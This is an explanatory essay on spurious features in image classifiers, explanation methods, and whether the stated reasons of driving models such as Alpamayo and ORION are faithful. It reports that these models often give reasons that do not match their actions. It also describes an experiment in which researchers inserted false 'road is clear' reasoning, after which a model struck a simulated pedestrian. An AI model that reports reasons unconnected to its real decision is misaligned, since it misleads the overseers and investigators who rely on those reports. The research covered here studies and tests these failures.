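Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when training on attacked data reduces reliance on spurious features. They trained a simple classifier on artificial data, used it to generate attacks, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. With ℓ∞ attacks, the second classifier relied less on the spurious feature when that feature was moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was almost perfect, it relied less on the spurious feature only if the core feature was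 easier to learn. Grass is probably easier to learn than the shape of a cow, so this training may make things worse in the cases that worry people most. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial data with known features, and nobody can measure as precisely how easily a real network learns the shape of a cow.

### Penalising use of the background

Core Risk Minimization trains a network using masks that show which pixels belong to the object. Singla and colleagues gave each training photo x a mask c, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. They then trained the network on x + z ⊙ (1 − c), where z is random noise, so that the object stays clear and the rest of the image becomes unreliable. If a photo has no mask, c is set to 1 everywhere, so no noise is added and training is the same as usual.

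Constant noise made the networks worse on clean photos, so Singla and colleagues added it to only about half of the training batches. They also tried a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the object. The penalty is ‖(1 − c) ⊙ ∇ℓ‖², where ∇ℓ gives the effect on the error of a tiny change to each pixel. They trained ResNet-50 networks in each way, with these average results over four runs:

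| Training | Accuracy on clean photos | Accuracy with noise outside the object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% |
| Noise outside the object | 73.7% | 59.2% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% |
| Noise and penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% |

The combined method gained almost 12 points on the noisy photos and lost nothing on the clean ones, so relying on the object need not reduce accuracy. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, which should improve results on such photos whether or not the network would recognise a cow on a beach. The penalty alone, without noise in training, gained only 2.4 points, not much more than the variation between runs. The masks also often missed part of the object, although crowd workers confirmed that about 95% of the neuron-class pairs used to make them highlighted the same thing from photo to photo.

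*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses real changes of background and a remedy that needs much less computation. A network that favours the background has usually learned core features of the object too, so the method keeps the earlier layers and retrains only the last one, on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. The paper reports that this clearly improved accuracy on swapped backgrounds, on objects with no background, and on objects pasted onto paintings, which the network had not seen in training. It helped only a little on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where the background isn't the main thing that changes.

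Neuhaus and colleagues' method, SpuFix, reduces reliance on spurious features without retraining the network. A class's score is a sum of contributions from different components. When the bird-feeder component raises the score for "hummingbird", SpuFix sets that contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Because it works class by class, it could stop mountains from counting towards "marmot" while they still count towards "volcano", which deleting the mountain neuron can't do. They report less reliance on the spurious features and a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy, even in networks of a different design from the one they had searched. However, SpuFix can only remove cues that have already been found, and a new shift may involve an undiscovered cue.

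### Teaching a network the parts

A mask shows where an object is but not what its parts are. Li and colleagues had 50 people outline the parts of objects in 100 photos for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, reusing existing outlines for 90 of the classes. This took about 8,000 hours and produced more than 406,000 outlines. Deciding what counts as a part was difficult. They used part lists from Wikidata, a public database, where available, and otherwise asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. A hammer has a handle, a striker and a head, but a flatworm has no obvious parts, so they counted the whole worm as one part.

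A second network learned from these outlines and labelled the parts in the remaining photos. Li and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to name the object, while small extra layers used its internal features to predict a map of the parts. The training error was L_cls + λL_seg, where L_cls measures mistakes about the class, L_seg measures mistakes about the parts, and λ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the main network to reduce both kinds of mistake, so its features have to carry information about heads, wheels and handles.

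The gains were small. With adversarial training, accuracy on ordinary photos rose from 67.1% to 67.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 38.1% to 39.1%. Average accuracy on four shifted collections (sketches, artwork styles, distortions and difficult photos) rose from 24.6% to 25.2%. Without adversarial training, this average rose from 23.3% to 23.6%, and accuracy on sketches fell by 0.1 percentage points. Differences this small might not reappear if the models were retrained. But none of the four collections was designed to show objects against unusual backgrounds, so these tests may not cover the shift that knowledge of parts should help with most.

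Li and colleagues remove the extra layers after training, so the finished network takes no more computing to run than an ordinary one, but it doesn't display the parts. They also built a two-stage version that first draws the map of parts and then names the object from that map, so a person could see what the second stage used. It scored 67.3% on ordinary photos and 38.7% under attack, both only half a point below the other version, but it needed 60.9 million weights instead of 25.6 million and much more computing.

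### Models that decide from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model turns a picture into a list of concept scores, such as "hooked beak" or "red wing", and decides using only those scores. In the simplest kind, the score for a class y is w₁c₁ + … + w_K c_K + b, where each c is a concept score and each w is how much that concept counts for y. A person can read the weights, and can correct a concept score to see how the answer changes. A prototype network compares patches of the picture with patches stored from training and adds up the similarities. It can show the two patches side by side, but it calculates their similarity from learned numbers, so it may have matched the blue sky in both patches when a person sees two matching beaks.

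Earlier studies disagreed on whether models that rely on object parts are harder to fool. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attributed the disagreement to different tests, and compared a standard classifier with a concept model built on the same ResNet-50. They used an image generator to change pictures gradually and to switch attributes, such as a bird's colouring, on or off. They then counted how often each classifier's prediction changed.

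On pictures of birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the other model at every strength of both kinds of change. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference for five switched attributes remained statistically significant. On a simpler dataset with ten kinds of object, both models hardly ever changed their answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a prototype network, and concluded that readable intermediate steps change where models are sensitive rather than making them more robust in general.

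The bird result is weaker evidence against concept models than it seems, because switching five of a bird's fifteen attributes may make it closer to another species, and then a changed answer would be reasonable. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that deciding from concepts makes a model stable.

The concept model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) did better on a test designed to expose reliance on the background. It uses three large pretrained models. CLIP, which matches pictures to text, suggests concepts that fit the photo, GroundingDINO locates them, and SAM cuts out the regions. The classifier gives each region i a score g for each class, multiplies it by an attention weight α, and adds the results, so the score for class y is Σ α_{i,y} g_{i,y}. Each term is one region's contribution, and the explanation lists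 the same terms that produced the answer.

Eisenberg and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst. On Waterbirds, their model reached 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier concept model they tested. They acknowledge that methods without readable concepts can score higher, but some of those methods use labels for the background of each training photo, so the comparison isn't quite even. Their model also needs more computation, because all three pretrained models have to process every new photo before the classifier can start.

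### What the name of a concept leaves out

Eisenberg and colleagues' explanation shows exactly how the model adds up the contributions of each region, but it explains the decision less completely. A person can see that the wing region contributed most, but how much each region counts depends on attention weights, which the main version of the model calculates from unlabelled features rather than the named concepts. The model also learns its concept scores from CLIP's judgements. In Singla and colleagues' noise tests on 42 pretrained models, the versions of CLIP built on transformers (the design behind most recent large models) relied less on the object than any other type of model tested. If CLIP partly recognises "webbed feet" by the water around them, a model trained to match its judgements may do so too, and the label will still look correct in nearly every photo of a duck.

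Concept scores can also carry information that their labels don't describe, a problem researchers call leakage. A score is usually a number such as 0.73, not a yes or no. When training rewards only the final answer, small differences in the score for "hooked beak" can pass on information about the bird's size, the background or anything else that helps. Training each concept on its own labels limits leakage, but it requires people to label the concepts. Because of leakage, a correct concept on the display is not evidence that the model used it the way a person would.

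A model can also be interpretable and still rely on a misleading concept. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test in which the training photos of beds had cats on them and the test photos had dogs. "Cat" was one of the concepts, so anyone who read the weights could have seen that it counted towards "bed". When the experimenters set the cat concept to zero, the simple weighted-sum model recognised no beds, because it had relied entirely on the cat. After the same treatment, a more flexible concept model averaged 83.1% accuracy over six shifts of this kind, about five points more than the weighted-sum model.

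Interpretability exposed the shortcut here before anyone had to collect photos of beds with dogs, but it did not give the model the knowledge of beds it lacked. An engineer would still need better data, both to retrain the model and to confirm that the repair had worked.

### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

For some shifts, the networks that score best on ordinary photos also do best on the altered ones. Moayeri and colleagues plotted their networks' ordinary accuracy against their accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photos with added blur, noise, fog and similar damage. The ratio between the two was roughly the same for every network, so ordinary accuracy was enough to predict accuracy on ImageNet-C.

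Relying on backgrounds stopped working on ObjectNet, where people photographed household objects in their own homes, in odd positions and against unusual backgrounds. The adversarially trained networks did worse there than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Fog and blur affect both a cow and the field behind it, but the cow still appears in a field. ObjectNet shows objects without their usual backgrounds, so networks that rely on those backgrounds lose more accuracy. The new angles may explain some of the loss, since they change how the object itself looks.

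The noise tests also reveal large differences between networks with nearly equal ordinary scores. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, two standard classifiers, differ by 0.37 points on clean photos but by 9.23 points when Singla and colleagues add noise outside the object.

Even so, methods designed to handle distribution shift barely beat ordinary training in the broad comparisons that Moayeri and colleagues cite, because most of these methods help only with certain shifts.

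### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a model need not be opaque to be accurate. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form people have restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the subject. If such a model can be as accurate as an opaque one, nobody should have to rely on an opaque model, or on a separate explanation of it that might be wrong, for an important decision.

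Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, agree that the conflict often disappears once people specify where they will use the model and what for. They observe that the debate has centred on predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. The data for these predictions are usually in a table with columns like age and number of previous convictions. Each column already means something, so a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms can be both readable and accurate, and a complicated model is often little better.

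A photograph has no such columns, because the red value of a single pixel means nothing by itself. A readable model of pictures must therefore first learn its concepts with a network, which is as hard to understand as any other. Rudin's argument can still hold for the final step, from concepts to answer, but it applies much less to the step from pixels to concepts, where most of the difficulty lies and where the network can confuse a wheel with the road under it.

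Grote and Buchholz say that a real trade-off exists only when the two aims can't both be met in full and each option is better in some respect. Li and colleagues' two networks are a small example, because one is half a point more accurate and takes less computing to run, while the other shows its map of parts. Half a point on ImageNet is a small loss in exchange for a check that would catch serious mistakes. The loss appears to be larger on Waterbirds, where the methods with the best scores offer no such check. The evidence from images therefore shows that a model can have a readable final step and lose little accuracy, but not that this is always the case.

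### From photographs to roads

None of these experiments tested a network that drives, and results from photographs may not carry over. ImageNet photos mostly show one large object. A pedestrian 150 metres away may cover only a few pixels, with no visible arms or legs, and a parked car may hide all but a pedestrian's head. In such cases the surroundings are legitimate evidence. A network that ignores everything outside the object might recognise a pedestrian later than one that also uses the fact that people tend to appear near crossings.

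Relying on context also causes errors in street scenes. Moayeri and colleagues cite a study in which networks that mark out the pavement in a picture struggled when there were no cars next to it. For a self-driving car that has to know where people walk, an empty street at night would then be a distribution shift. Outlining pavements more carefully in the training images might not fix this, because inaccurate outlines did not cause the problem. The network needs training examples of pavements without cars beside them.

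Driving planners can also use named concepts, as CW-Net does, but the right concepts are less obvious than they are for identifying birds. A planner has to account for a cyclist's speed and whether she has looked over her shoulder, which a list of bicycle parts would not include. To find out whether such concepts reduce failures, researchers would have to train two planners on the same recordings, with one restricted to deciding from the named concepts, and compare their collisions and interventions when driving in places that differ from the recordings. Changing one concept at a time and checking whether the path changes as it should would show whether the names are reliable.

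## Can explanations show which cues a network uses?

An explanation is a picture, concept or sentence offered as the reason for one output of a network. It is faithful if it shows what caused the output, but an unfaithful explanation can be just as convincing, because people judge explanations by whether they match their expectations. If a car brakes and its screen highlights a cyclist, most passengers will accept that the car braked for the cyclist. To check, someone has to change the cyclist, the network or the explanation and see what else changes.

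### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind colours each pixel i of a picture x by the size of the gradient, |∂f_y/∂x_i|, which measures how much the score f_y for a class y would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses almost the same calculation to adjust the weights, so a map takes very little extra computing. Grad-CAM, another common method, works at a late layer. It weights each group of units by its effect on the score and adds up the weighted activity at each location, which usually produces a smooth patch over part of the object.

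A gradient can be misleading because it describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a network's score for "cyclist" is h + w, capped at 1, where h measures the evidence for a helmet and w the evidence for a wheel. If both equal 1, the sum is 2, and a slight change to either leaves the score at 1. The gradient is therefore zero and the map is blank, even though the network used only the helmet and the wheel.

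A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging each pixel's gradient over a series of pictures that fade in from black to the original, then multiplying that average by how much the pixel changed. The helmet and wheel now get credit, but a black tyre gets none because its pixels stay black throughout. Starting from white would give the tyre credit and take it away from a white helmet, so the map depends partly on the starting colour, which is not a property of the network.

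### Damaging the network to test the map

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards. A map that explains what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation, popular for its crisp pictures, gave nearly the same maps after the later layers had become random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines whatever is in a picture without any training.

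They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the pictures. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a properly trained network. A sharp outline of a bird looks like a good explanation to people because they would also have looked at the bird, but such an outline can be drawn without a network.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. To check whether the map highlights the pixels the network relies on, a tester can cover the highlighted pixels and see whether the score falls more than it does when covering equally large areas elsewhere. But covered pictures are unlike the training data, so Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches.

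In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could expose a cue that the user doesn't already suspect. They added artefacts such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to training pictures, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on these artefacts. They then tested saliency maps, explanations based on concepts, and methods that list the training pictures with the most influence on an answer. None of these was effective when the user didn't know what to look for. Blur was especially hard to detect because it has no outline for a saliency map to highlight. Saliency maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the network did not rely on.

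This seems to conflict with Neuhaus and colleagues' finding that networks used bird feeders and graffiti as cues, but they searched every class systematically and confirmed their suspicions with real photographs. A crash investigator with one heatmap of one event has no such search or confirmation to rely on, and should treat it as a suggestion about what to test.

### Sparse autoencoders

A heatmap shows which part of an image a network responded to, but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights a wheel, the network may have used the wheel's shape, its colour or the strip of road beneath it. Researchers now try to list the features a network uses with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activity of a larger one.

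Let h be the list of n numbers that one layer produces for a picture. An autoencoder turns h into a much longer list, z = max(0, Wh + b), and then approximates h as ĥ = Dz + c. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣz_j. The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises using many entries of z at once. If the layer stores cars and dogs in the same units, which is called superposition, the longer list has room for a separate entry for each. People name an entry by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

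Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. The autoencoder's entries were more likely than CLIP's own units to respond to a single recognisable thing. Changing an entry also changed what a connected language model wrote about the picture, so at least some entries affected the output.

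In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues found that only about 10% to 15% of units and autoencoder features could steer the model. Because the autoencoder has many more features than CLIP has units, it still supplied thousands more that could. Suppressing selected features improved results on Waterbirds, the test with land birds and water birds on the wrong backgrounds. An engineer could therefore use such features to repair a model as well as diagnose it.

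The list may change from one run to the next, though. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on similar data can produce very different sets of features, and proposed a more stable design. If "roadside grass" is in one list but not another, its absence is poor evidence that the network ignores grass. Rebuilding is also imperfect, so the list omits whatever ĥ leaves out, which could include a dangerous cue. These experiments used general image models, so a carmaker would have to repeat the work on its own planner and confirm each suspected cue by changing it.

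### CW-Net, where the planner acts on the concepts

In Motional and MIT's CW-Net, the last part of the planner works only from the named concepts on the display, so the explanation is part of the decision. Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, calls these explanations "causally faithful" and contrasts them with ordinary-language explanations, which may be easy to understand but wrong.

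The team tried it on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator at the wheel. In both the traffic cone and cyclist cases, the display corrected a mistaken idea about the car. In the cone case, it also helped the researchers predict the stops and eventually fix the fault.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations improve people's mental models of the car. These two cases support that conclusion for people who test self-driving cars for a living, and show what kind of mistake a label can correct. They don't show how often predictions were correct with and without the display, or whether someone with no training would have drawn the same conclusions.

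The cyclist case also limits the claim that the labels are faithful. Tomov writes that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but in that test a backup system outside the planner braked the car. The labels described the planner accurately but didn't cover the backup system, so an investigator would also need a record of which system acted.

In the traffic cone case, the label showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there, but not what in the scene had activated that concept. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's past training data, which narrows the possible explanations but doesn't identify the cue. CW-Net therefore shows how concepts lead to actions, but a neural network still derives those concepts from sensor data and could be relying on almost any cue. Leakage is also possible in CW-Net.

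CW-Net's explanations seem to have little effect on how well it drives. Tomov reports a difference of less than 1% in a benchmark against leading planners. The result would be stronger evidence if a manufacturer reproduced it with the software it puts on the road.

### How Alpamayo writes a reason

Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, produces a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then a path for the car. Researchers call such systems vision-language-action models because they take in images and generate both words and driving actions.

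In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a language model takes in images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, then generates the reason word by word. A smaller network then produces the path. It starts with random numbers a and adds 0.1 × v(a, o, r) to them in each of ten steps. Here o is the camera and motion information, r is the reason, and v is a correction the network has learned to calculate. The result is 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second, that set the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns.

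Because v depends on o as well as r, the path can respond to a pedestrian whom the reason omits. This is a sensible safeguard, but it also means the path need not depend on the reason at all. The reason comes before the path, but that alone doesn't make it a cause. CW-Net's final stage, by contrast, takes only the concepts as input.

The reasons in Alpamayo's training data are other people's guesses about why human drivers acted as they did. An annotator watches two seconds of recorded driving and notes whatever might matter. The annotator then watches six more seconds, selects what the driver did from a fixed list of decisions, and writes a reason that mentions only things noted earlier. This prevents anyone from explaining a decision by something that happened after it. People checked roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

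Alpamayo learns to write what a careful observer would say about a human's driving. The procedure doesn't include the driver's own reasons or any information about Alpamayo's calculations. The model's explanations are designed to be plausible, but they are faithful only if the path it plans depends on them.

NVIDIA tries to strengthen this connection in a final training stage that rewards the model for giving reasons that another AI model rates highly, choosing paths that agree with those reasons, and choosing good paths. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage raised the ratings of the reasons by 45% and the agreement between reasons and paths by 37%.

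Compared with a similar NVIDIA model that predicts only a path, Alpamayo-R1 was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It produces a reason and a path in 99 milliseconds, fast enough for a moving car, and NVIDIA has tested it on city streets. These are NVIDIA's own figures, but they are good evidence that learning to write reasons can help a model drive.

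### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reports

Better driving doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are true. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. A student who writes out an argument before answering may do better because they thought about the problem, even if the answer doesn't follow from the argument. Likewise, training a network to name hazards could improve how it represents them without making its path depend on any particular sentence it writes.

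Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after the reward stage on 200 examples. An annotator judged whether each reason fitted the scene, and the team checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The later version's path improved most reliably when its reason was also better. But it often improved when the two reasons were equally good or equally wrong, and sometimes when the earlier version's reason was better. This shows that driving can improve without better reasons, but 200 examples split into so many groups are too few to show how often that happens.

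### Do the reasons match the scene?

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) report much worse figures. They ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded scenes. According to their abstract, the model's reasons matched the scene less than half the time, with an overall fidelity of 42.5%, and agreed with its own action 48.3% of the time on average. However, their method doesn't support the conclusion that most of what Alpamayo writes is false.

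The 42.5% is the average of two scores, 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions. The object score is the number of objects that are both mentioned in the reason and present in the scene, divided by the number that are either mentioned or are relevant and nearby. Suppose the reason is "slow down for the car ahead" and that car is there, but the relevant nearby objects also include a car in the next lane and a person on the pavement. The reason is correct but scores only 33%, because it mentions one of the three objects. NVIDIA trained the model to mention only what influenced its decision, so it loses points for correctly leaving out the others.

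The list of nearby objects came from automatic labels that covered only cars, people, trailers and trams, so it can't be used to check mentions of red lights or traffic cones. A pedestrian counted as relevant if they were within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. The "94 missed pedestrians" in the abstract are therefore 94 outputs, out of 282, in which someone was in that area and the sentence didn't mention them. Some of these omissions may be serious, but the count doesn't show that the path failed to account for those people or that they were near it.

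The objects the model reported were usually there. Mayumu and colleagues confirmed 98.1% of the vehicles it reported ahead and 75.4% of the crossing traffic it reported, and found nonexistent objects in 8.9% of its outputs.

The agreement between reasons and actions is also hard to interpret. The paper reports rates of 100% for keeping to the lane and for nudging sideways, 69.0% for slowing and 62.1% for stopping. All are well above the 48.3% average, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. It also counts a stop only if the car is almost stationary at the end of the path, so a car that has begun braking for a distant red light would count as a mismatch, even if it was about to stop as stated.

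Still, some stated stops that fail the test could be real contradictions, and stating that the car will stop when it carries on is dangerous. Changing only the random seed also changed the reason in 88 of the 100 scenes. Some of these changes may be in wording only, but a passenger or investigator would see just one version.

When Mayumu and colleagues also blurred and partly covered the front camera's images, 97.7% of the paths changed. In 14.3% of the tests, the path changed but the reason stayed the same, so anyone monitoring only the reasons would have missed the change. But each path starts from random numbers, so it would vary somewhat even without altered images. The paper doesn't state how large a difference counted as a change, or compare the changes with the differences between two runs on clean images.

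A later version, Alpamayo 1.5, scored much higher under a different scoring method. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), an automatic judge rated 75.9% of 730 reasons correct. A monitoring program then caught 86.4% of the incorrect reasons and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones, or about 152 justified alarms and 57 false ones. The monitor could therefore be useful for choosing among several candidate reasons. The 75.9% and the earlier 42.5% measure different things in different models, so they don't show that Alpamayo improved, and neither figure shows whether the path depended on the reason.

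### Replacing the reason and watching the path

Researchers can test this by replacing the reason a model gives while keeping the images the same. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) did this in the driving simulator CARLA with Alpamayo and ORION, another model that generates text before a path. To check the method, they first removed each model's own reason and put the same words back, which changed nothing.

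ORION's path hardly depended on what its stated reasons meant, even though those reasons agreed with its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that ORION had written before braking, the predicted path became an average of 0.437 metres shorter. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's text and path agreed because both responded to the same images.

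Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text it was given. On an empty road, a reason that mentioned a pedestrian shortened its predicted path over two seconds by 0.346 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. These small effects added up when a false reason about a car ahead was inserted at every step, and after about six seconds the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. The low agreement scores were partly due to timing, because Alpamayo often kept generating "slow down" after the car was already crawling.

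A path that depends on the model's stated reason isn't always safer, because a mistake in the reason can cause a crash. With a pedestrian near the kerb, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped when its reasoning was left unaltered. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted a statement that the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it did so in three of four. It always stopped for a car blocking the lane, whatever the inserted text. The meaning of ORION's sentences has little effect on its path, which largely protects it from such mistakes but also means the sentences can't be used to explain the path.

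These effects may be smaller on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real camera footage, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that unfamiliar simulated images probably made it rely more on the text, so they regard their figures for Alpamayo as upper limits.

Real footage gives a similar ranking. At the Korean university KAIST, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons of four models on recorded drives. Any change of wording can disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared what remained with the shift caused by blanking the model's cameras. These percentages follow from their average distances, with AutoVLA's taken from the same recordings as Alpamayo's:

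| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7.4% | −0.7% | 0.9% |
| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 14.5% |

ORION and AutoVLA responded more to losing the text than to having its meaning changed, while Alpamayo 1.5 did the opposite. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed the path no more than rewording it did, but a wrong decision in the text moved the path by a further 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by about 2 metres. A correct reason may mostly repeat what the path network already has from the cameras, so removing it makes little difference, while a false one can still change the path.

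Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reason and action as weak because even the change of meaning with the largest effect moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. But that is a severe comparison, since a sentence should not affect the path as much as the cameras do. A shift of 2 metres can still put a car in the wrong lane.

Both teams found a stronger connection in Alpamayo 1.5 than in R1. NVIDIA's reward stage may be the reason, since both teams say the public release of R1 lacks it. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, version 1.5 also has a better language model and more training data, so the reward stage may not explain the whole difference. Mayumu and colleagues tested the public R1, so their results come from a model without the training meant to make reasons and paths agree.

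### Left, right and missing objects

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched its unedited reasons. AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its reasons, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly less than the half expected by chance.

The result depends on where the path ended, so it may look worse than it is. Many of Alpamayo's sideways moves are nudges, in which the car shifts over to pass an obstacle and then returns to the middle of its lane. On a straight road, such a path ends roughly where it would have ended without the nudge, and on a bend the endpoint mostly reflects the bend. Mayumu and colleagues used a different test and found that Alpamayo-R1's nudges always agreed with its reasons. Measuring the car's position relative to the lane as it passes the obstacle would help settle the matter.

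In a further experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the images instead of the words. They erased the object given as a model's reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging because it shows that the explanations depend on what is in front of the car. But the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right for a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

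Models can also be good at answering questions about causes without driving accordingly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene were affecting the car (such as a green light), which could soon affect it (perhaps a pedestrian waiting at the crossing), and which were irrelevant (perhaps a parked car). The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Across the models, accuracy on the questions had no statistical relationship with how well their paths adapted to hypothetical changes in the scene.

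Asking a model to consider what would happen if it acted differently may not help either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* found that this mainly shifts which actions a model chooses and does little to tie its reasons to what is in the images. A model that brakes more often after such reasoning may do better in a test full of hazards without recognising them any better.

### Can training make the reasons faithful?

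In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubt that explanations are worth adding to a planner that has learned the wrong causes, such as its own past speed. They try to remove those causes during training instead. Foutter and colleagues kept the explanations and trained a planner to make them consistent.

They divided each output into a description of the scene, a justification, a decision and a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checked five links between these parts, including whether the description fitted the images and whether the path matched the decision. They trained Pinocchio on labels from Google's Gemini, which matched the majority label of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link. During training, they rewarded the planner for passing Pinocchio's checks and for staying close to the human driver's path.

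They trained it on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Before any reward training, all five links were consistent in 27.7% of outputs. Rewarding only the path raised this to 43.4%. Adding Pinocchio's checks raised it to 61.4%, but made the average path error about 4% larger than with the path reward alone. Training the reasons directly therefore improved them more than training only for better driving did.

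A consistent explanation can still be false. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could pass every check while calculating its path in some other way. For instance, a shadow that tends to fall on that stretch of road could cause the planner both to write that it is slowing for a cyclist and to slow down. Inconsistency proves that something is wrong with an explanation, but only an intervention, such as removing the cyclist or overwriting the decision, can show that the cyclist caused the planner to slow down.

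They also tested whether consistent reasoning helps with rare dangers, by using Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. They report that their planner recognised the hazard and responded because of it 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes and three, which are too few to show a real difference.

The result is clearer from the paths alone, which responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes for the new planner and 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. Gemini inserted the hazards, judged the responses and supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio, so the comparison needs an independent judge. None of the planners had trained on artificial images, and none drove through the scenes. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo gave yielding as its reason but planned a path that steered without slowing down.

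## We rely on medicines and human drivers we do not understand. Is a network different?

Several philosophers think people should worry less about whether they can explain what a network does, because everyone already relies on things nobody can fully explain, including medicines and other people. Most of these philosophers had medical uses in mind, such as reading scans and predicting who will fall ill, and some of their arguments change when the network drives a car.

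### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) takes both examples from the philosopher Alex John London and responds to his 2019 defence of opaque systems.

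London thinks we expect experts to explain themselves because we have fields like structural engineering in mind. An engineer can calculate why a bridge will hold, but doctors know much less about the causes they work with. He argues that patients need a correct diagnosis or a treatment that works, and that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than theory to whether they will get one. If doctors choose a less accurate system because it is simpler, some patients will come to harm. London calls a blanket preference for simplicity "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it brings a benefit that makes up for this harm.

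The argument depends most on the claim that testing is a better guide than theory, and London has good evidence for it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped one trial of vitamin supplements in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements were getting more cancer than those who weren't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most had a plausible theory behind them.

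London also discusses the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. He says the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for a different question, such as which patients would be in most danger without that care. He would limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, and would test it again as medical practice changes.

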